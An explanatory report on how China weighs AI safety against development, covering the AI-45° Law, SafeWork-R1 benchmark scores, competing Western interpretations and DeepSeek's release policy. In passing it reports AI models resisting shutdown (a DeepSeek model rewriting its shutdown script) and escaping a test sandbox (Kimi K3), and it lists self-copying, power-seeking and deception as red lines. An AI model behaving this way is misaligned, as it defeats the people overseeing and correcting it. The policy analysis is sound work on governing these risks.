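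Xue Lan connects these warnings to the government. He advises the State Council, and he chaired the science ministry's expert committee that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control, five years before Xi made the same demand at WAIC. He also co-wrote, with Yao and Bengio, a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI. Xue, at least, can thus promote the government's formula of "equal emphasis" while taking extinction seriously.

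Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation outside the association, has focused on practical methods. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. In September 2026 Concordia asked in a headline in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models. Fu had been largely reassuring on that question.

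### The AI-45° Law

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that AI safety and capability should ideally improve at the same rate. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, progress would then follow a 45-degree line. The researchers allow some deviation, but believe that capability has advanced far ahead of safety, leaving the world with "crippled AI" that is powerful but fragile. They present the "law" as a guiding principle, not as a pattern found in data.

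The resemblance to the two wings is obvious, but Yang and colleagues don't mention the official phrase. Their account of the dangerous parts of the graph draws on the International Dialogues and on Anthropic's policy of tightening safeguards as models become more capable.

The graph has two warning lines below the diagonal. The red line marks catastrophic or irreversible danger, with five examples from the dialogues: AI that copies or improves itself without human control, seeks power, helps develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. The yellow line is an earlier warning. A model that has not reached it needs only basic tests, whereas a more capable one needs stricter proof of safety.

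A later paper, *R²AI* (2025), adds that rising above the diagonal "may unnecessarily stall innovation". It treats short departures from the line as tolerable, but says that staying below it raises the risk of catastrophe. The internet regulator's handbook warned against the same two mistakes. One reason to prefer errors above the line is that a company can usually make up for a delay, while nobody can reverse a catastrophe.

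### What SafeWork-R1 measured

The laboratory tried to put the law into practice with a model it trained itself, described in Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025). It started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that handles text and images, and trained it in four stages:

1. The model learned to reason in long chains of steps from worked examples.
2. It practised by reinforcement learning, in which training favours answers that score well. This stage began with general ability and then added safety and values.
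3. Further training shortened the model's reasoning.
4. The model learned to search for information and to judge how confident it should be in its answers.

Separate models called verifiers scored answers for safety, values and knowledge.

The model's average safety score across four benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 89.2%. The largest gain, from 38.2% to 90.5%, was on questions in which harmless-looking text and images combine to call for a cautious answer. The model also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. Its average score on five tests of general ability, including mathematics and science, rose from 61.2% to 68.9%. The headline safety improvement of 46.54% is relative to the original model's scores, not a gain in percentage points.

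One ability, following instructions precisely, got worse, with the score on the IF-Eval test falling from 86.3% to 74.9%. The laboratory called this "no significant drop", which is hard to accept for a loss of more than 11 points.

The results show that a developer can improve safety scores without lowering most capability scores. They don't show that safety training made the model more capable, since the laboratory also trained it for general ability. The four safety benchmarks don't test for the red-line dangers of self-copying or power-seeking. The laboratory also ran tests in which attackers tried to trick the model into harmful answers, and the share of harmless responses in long conversations rose from about 61% to 90%. But the laboratory's own safety verifier rated those answers, and staff who read some of them found that it had underrated the harm in several cases.

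### Two axes without a common unit

A 45-degree line has a definite meaning only if both axes use the same unit, and Yang and colleagues don't define one. SafeWork-R1 gained 25.8 points in safety and 7.7 in general ability, which plots as a line at about 73 degrees. Scoring the same safety tests out of 30 instead of 100 would have put the line at almost exactly 45 degrees, with no change in the model.

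The models' positions are just as hard to interpret. Read literally, the laboratory's averages put a model above the diagonal if its safety score is higher than its general score.

| Model | General ability (%) | Safety (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the starting model | 61.2 | 63.4 | +2.2 |
| SafeWork-R1 | 68.9 | 89.2 | +20.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 84.1 | +19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.6 | 75.3 | +2.7 |
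| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2 | 81.6 | −2.6 |

The laboratory does not believe that the starting model already complied with the law, or that SafeWork-R1 is so safe that it may be holding back innovation, but this measure implies both. The scores depend on how hard the tests are, and harder safety tests would push every model below the line.

Defenders of the law could reasonably reply that it is only a guide, and that it still makes sense to ask whether safety improves whenever capability does. But they would then be giving up the claim that the two should improve at the same *rate*, which separates the 45-degree line from a general wish for both.

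The warning lines don't need a common unit if developers treat them as separate tests. A tester can find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer without comparing its safety with its skill at mathematics. A yellow line would be more useful than the diagonal to the company with the untested model. If the model could help an intruder write working attack code, the company would have to meet a stricter standard of proof that it is safe before releasing it. Yang and colleagues leave the line's exact level to a scientific consensus that they say has yet to form.

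## How do Western researchers read it, and which reading does the evidence favour?

Western researchers disagree about how seriously to take the safety half of the pairing. Some think China's concern about safety is real and growing, and that other countries can work with it. Others think development comes first and safety talk mainly serves diplomacy. A third group thinks *anquan* and "controllable" chiefly mean political control. The record up to early December 2026 fits the development-first reading best. China enforces binding rules on content and labels, but it addresses the dangers of the most capable models through guidance, company promises and plans for a law.

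### A concern that others can work with

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, makes the hopeful case. It wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would achieve little if China carried on, so it has reason to ask whether China would take part. Its three-page memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists as evidence that China has been willing to engage since at least 2017.

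In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that humanity needs "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

The memo doesn't discuss the two-wings phrase, and it lists statements instead of binding rules. Officials made many of these statements to foreign audiences, so they might reflect politeness rather than worry about AI's risks.

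Documents for Chinese companies are better evidence, because a wish to impress foreigners can't fully explain guidance that Chinese developers are supposed to use. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the worry through earlier editions of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The 2024 edition did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

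### Development first, with a seat at the table

Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was to promote AI innovation for economic growth. But they also write that the association's experts "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks" and call its creation a victory for people who had warned about those risks for years.

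The association's history shows how both can be true. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to Max Tegmark's comments about a Chinese safety institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete to become that institute. The scientists thus wanted a body to reduce catastrophic risk, and the one that emerged could speak for China abroad without restricting Chinese developers.

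In their later article for AI Frontiers, the same researchers called frontier safety a "secondary priority" in China's policy at home and abroad. They also found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Both pieces date from 2025, before Xi's speech at WAIC.

### Political control

The political reading has no single advocate comparable to MIRI or Singer and colleagues. China Media Project comes closest, concluding that the official sense of *anquan* puts political security first. The order in which China regulated AI supports this. Singer and colleagues point out that rules on recommendation algorithms came in 2021 and rules on deepfakes in 2022, when the priority seemed to be content security. They add that the safety assessments under the 2023 rules focus mainly on politically sensitive output.

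David Cowhig, who translates Chinese policy texts, dismisses Western fears in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026), calling talk of an AI doomsday a distraction. He writes that Chinese leaders have been considering how AI might help build a country guided by Xi Jinping Thought. This claim is about what the leaders want from AI, and only indirectly about what they mean by *anquan*.

A ruling party that depends on managing information has an obvious reason to treat an AI that talks to millions of people as primarily a political matter. It also has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. The political reading can therefore be right even if Chinese leaders worry about loss of control, as long as they put political control first when deciding what to regulate and enforce.

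### What Xi's speech changed

Days after Xi spoke at WAIC in July 2026, DigiChina's *Forum* gathered comments from specialists who disagreed about what the speech meant.

Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, distinguished two easily confused terms. "Controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is narrower, and she thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. She knew of no earlier case of Xi using the second term specifically about AI.

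She still doubted that China's leaders share the worries of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested to her a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. A leader could want that without believing that a model might deceive its makers. But she saw Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks as one possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves.

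Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, made the most testable prediction. She expected more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. But she thought China would keep supporting open-source models for now, because their popularity gives it a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

Xiaomeng Lu, of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it in passing. She attributed the change to China's progress in AI. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and relied on regulating applications. As the models approach the frontier, she argued, a country that wants to lead has to engage with concerns that others share.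 Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic" and whether action would follow.

The speech weakened the claim that Chinese leaders mean only political control when they talk about AI safety. It is weaker evidence on whether they would ever put safety ahead of development. The readings lead to different expectations on three points.

| Point of disagreement | A concern others can work with | Development first | Political control |
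|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks *anquan* covers | Loss of control and misuse, as well as content | Mostly risks that companies can manage without slowing down | Unlawful speech and threats to Party rule first |
| Which side yields in a conflict | Sometimes development | Usually safety | Both, to political control |
| Whether words abroad become duties at home | Yes, with time | Rarely, if the duties are costly | Where they strengthen the state's hold |

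### Which risks does the word cover?

Official lists of AI risks are too varied for a purely political reading. At the November 2026 press conference where Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised faster work on an AI law, he also raised lost jobs, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence on AI, according to National Business Daily. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led set of tests for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Most of these concerns are about ordinary consumer and social protection rather than political censorship or preventing catastrophe.

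The same breadth weakens some of the hopeful evidence. MIRI quotes *The Economist*, which saw the 2024 Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision as Xi's clearest signal that he took extreme risks seriously. Singer and colleagues report that the official explanation of the plenum's decision instead referred to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". An official in Jiangsu province later called for research on "frontier safety technology", but only in a newspaper article.

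*Anquan* still covers threats from other countries. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times.

The best evidence that ordinary regulation now covers loss of control is a set of guidelines that the internet regulator and other bodies issued in May 2026. They cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. This probably refers more to an agent that makes a mistake during a task, such as deleting the wrong files, than to one that escapes its developers' control,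 but some of the same safeguards would help with both.

Enforcement covers much less than the lists do. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions against apps including the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also links the year's tougher enforcement to labelling, and to new rules for particular sectors. Visible labels help viewers recognise fakes and hidden ones help officials trace them, but neither kind makes a dangerous model safer.

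If a Chinese regulator stopped a model that had passed the content review but failed a test for dangerous abilities, that would be decisive evidence. Regulators may have had reason to act in August 2026, when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times mentions no response from a Chinese regulator, but this is only weak evidence of indifference, since officials may have dealt with the company privately.

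### Which side yields?

Safety gave way at least partly to development in 2023, when the internet regulator relaxed its draft rules for generative AI. Singer and colleagues link the change to the Party's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns. In their view, content security also eased as the emphasis moved to innovation. This fits poorly with the political reading, although the bans on subversive output remained.

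The NDRC's plans for a new law give some support to both readings. Wang promised to build safety into every stage of AI research, use and governance. He also promised to lower companies' compliance costs, to have agencies recognise one another's regulatory findings, and to review the rules regularly and change any that no longer fit. Regular review suits a fast-moving technology and could make the rules stricter or looser.

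Company practice suggests that safety testing seldom delays a launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had them by launch. The companies may have tested privately. The count also starts in the year before ChatGPT's release and gives minor and major releases equal weight, so it is better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how carefully they test.

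On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that could make development yield. Concordia AI had reported about a week earlier that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safety filters, and in 12% with them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the new rules. DeepSeek will rate each model on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, by comparing it with other companies' models:

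| Level in any one area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1: weaker than the strongest open model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2: at least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of red lines, measures to reduce the risk and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3: at least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

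A downloaded model does not include the filters on DeepSeek's servers, so the company will test every candidate for open release without them. It will not treat approval for the online service as approval to publish the weights. This partly answers the question about the untested model, since a company with this policy could sell access to the model while refusing to publish its weights.

But the levels are relative. If a rival publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next one could fall from L2 to L1 without being safer. There is some logic to this, because releasing a dangerous model may add little danger if anyone can already download a similar one, but it also lets the least careful publisher set the standard. For the red lines, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for L3 models.

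The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, product and operations as well as safety, law and policy. Liu (2026), in Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep rules they set for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

The test would be a Chinese company delaying a release on safety grounds for the first time. No such delay appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that two major Chinese models, GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4, may slip to 2027, but the reported causes are limits on advanced chips and barriers to distillation (training a model on a stronger one's output).

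American companies have made such delays. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Liu adds that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards.

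The reason for a delay matters as much as the delay. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to its open-source models, and says it is unclear whether the motive is alignment risk or fear of losing technology to foreigners. The form of a restriction could help show which it is. A safety rule should also stop downloads within China, because a model too dangerous to publish is dangerous in Chinese hands too. A rule that blocked only foreigners would suggest that the aim was to protect technology.

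### Do words abroad become duties at home?

China's message abroad on incident reporting now matches its plans at home. At the November press conference, Wang said that no country could solve AI safety alone and called for shared standards and cooperation on vulnerabilities and risk warnings, according to Sina Finance. If his plan for Chinese developers to report incidents themselves becomes law, companies in China will also have to do what China has proposed to other countries.

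Testing has changed less. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and allow for outsiders to audit open models, but it does not describe either as compulsory.

The best argument that the lack of a binding test for loss of control reflects China's priorities is that the state can act fast when it considers a risk urgent. The 2023 rules on generative AI went from a draft to legal force in about four months. The safety framework has included loss of control since September 2024, but more than two years later there is still no binding test for it.

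A defender of the hopeful reading could reply that the comparison is unfair, because officials can check a chatbot's political answers with a list of questions, while researchers are still working out how to test whether a model would escape control. A rushed legal test might be useless. This better explains why there is no pass mark than why companies have no duty to test and report the results, since they could do that with imperfect methods.

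A rule that required companies to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, and let a regulator act on a failure, would decide this point. It would be more convincing if it also covered models that companies use only in-house, which the 2023 rules exempt. Schaefer's forecast points in this direction. If the AI law imposes duties only on services offered to the public, the development-first reading will be stronger.

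### Western governments promise both too

The phrase alone cannot support any of the readings, because Western governments and companies also promise both safety and progress. Their record is also mixed. AI Frontiers describes compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide. Mills reports that in July 2026 the European Union postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Singer and colleagues note that the United States renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under an administration that stressed opportunity over safety. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founding document did raise catastrophic and existential risks a month later.

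The clearer difference is in law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. China had no equivalent requirement by early December. But SB 53 doesn't require models to pass a government test before release, so a Chinese law that did would be stricter.
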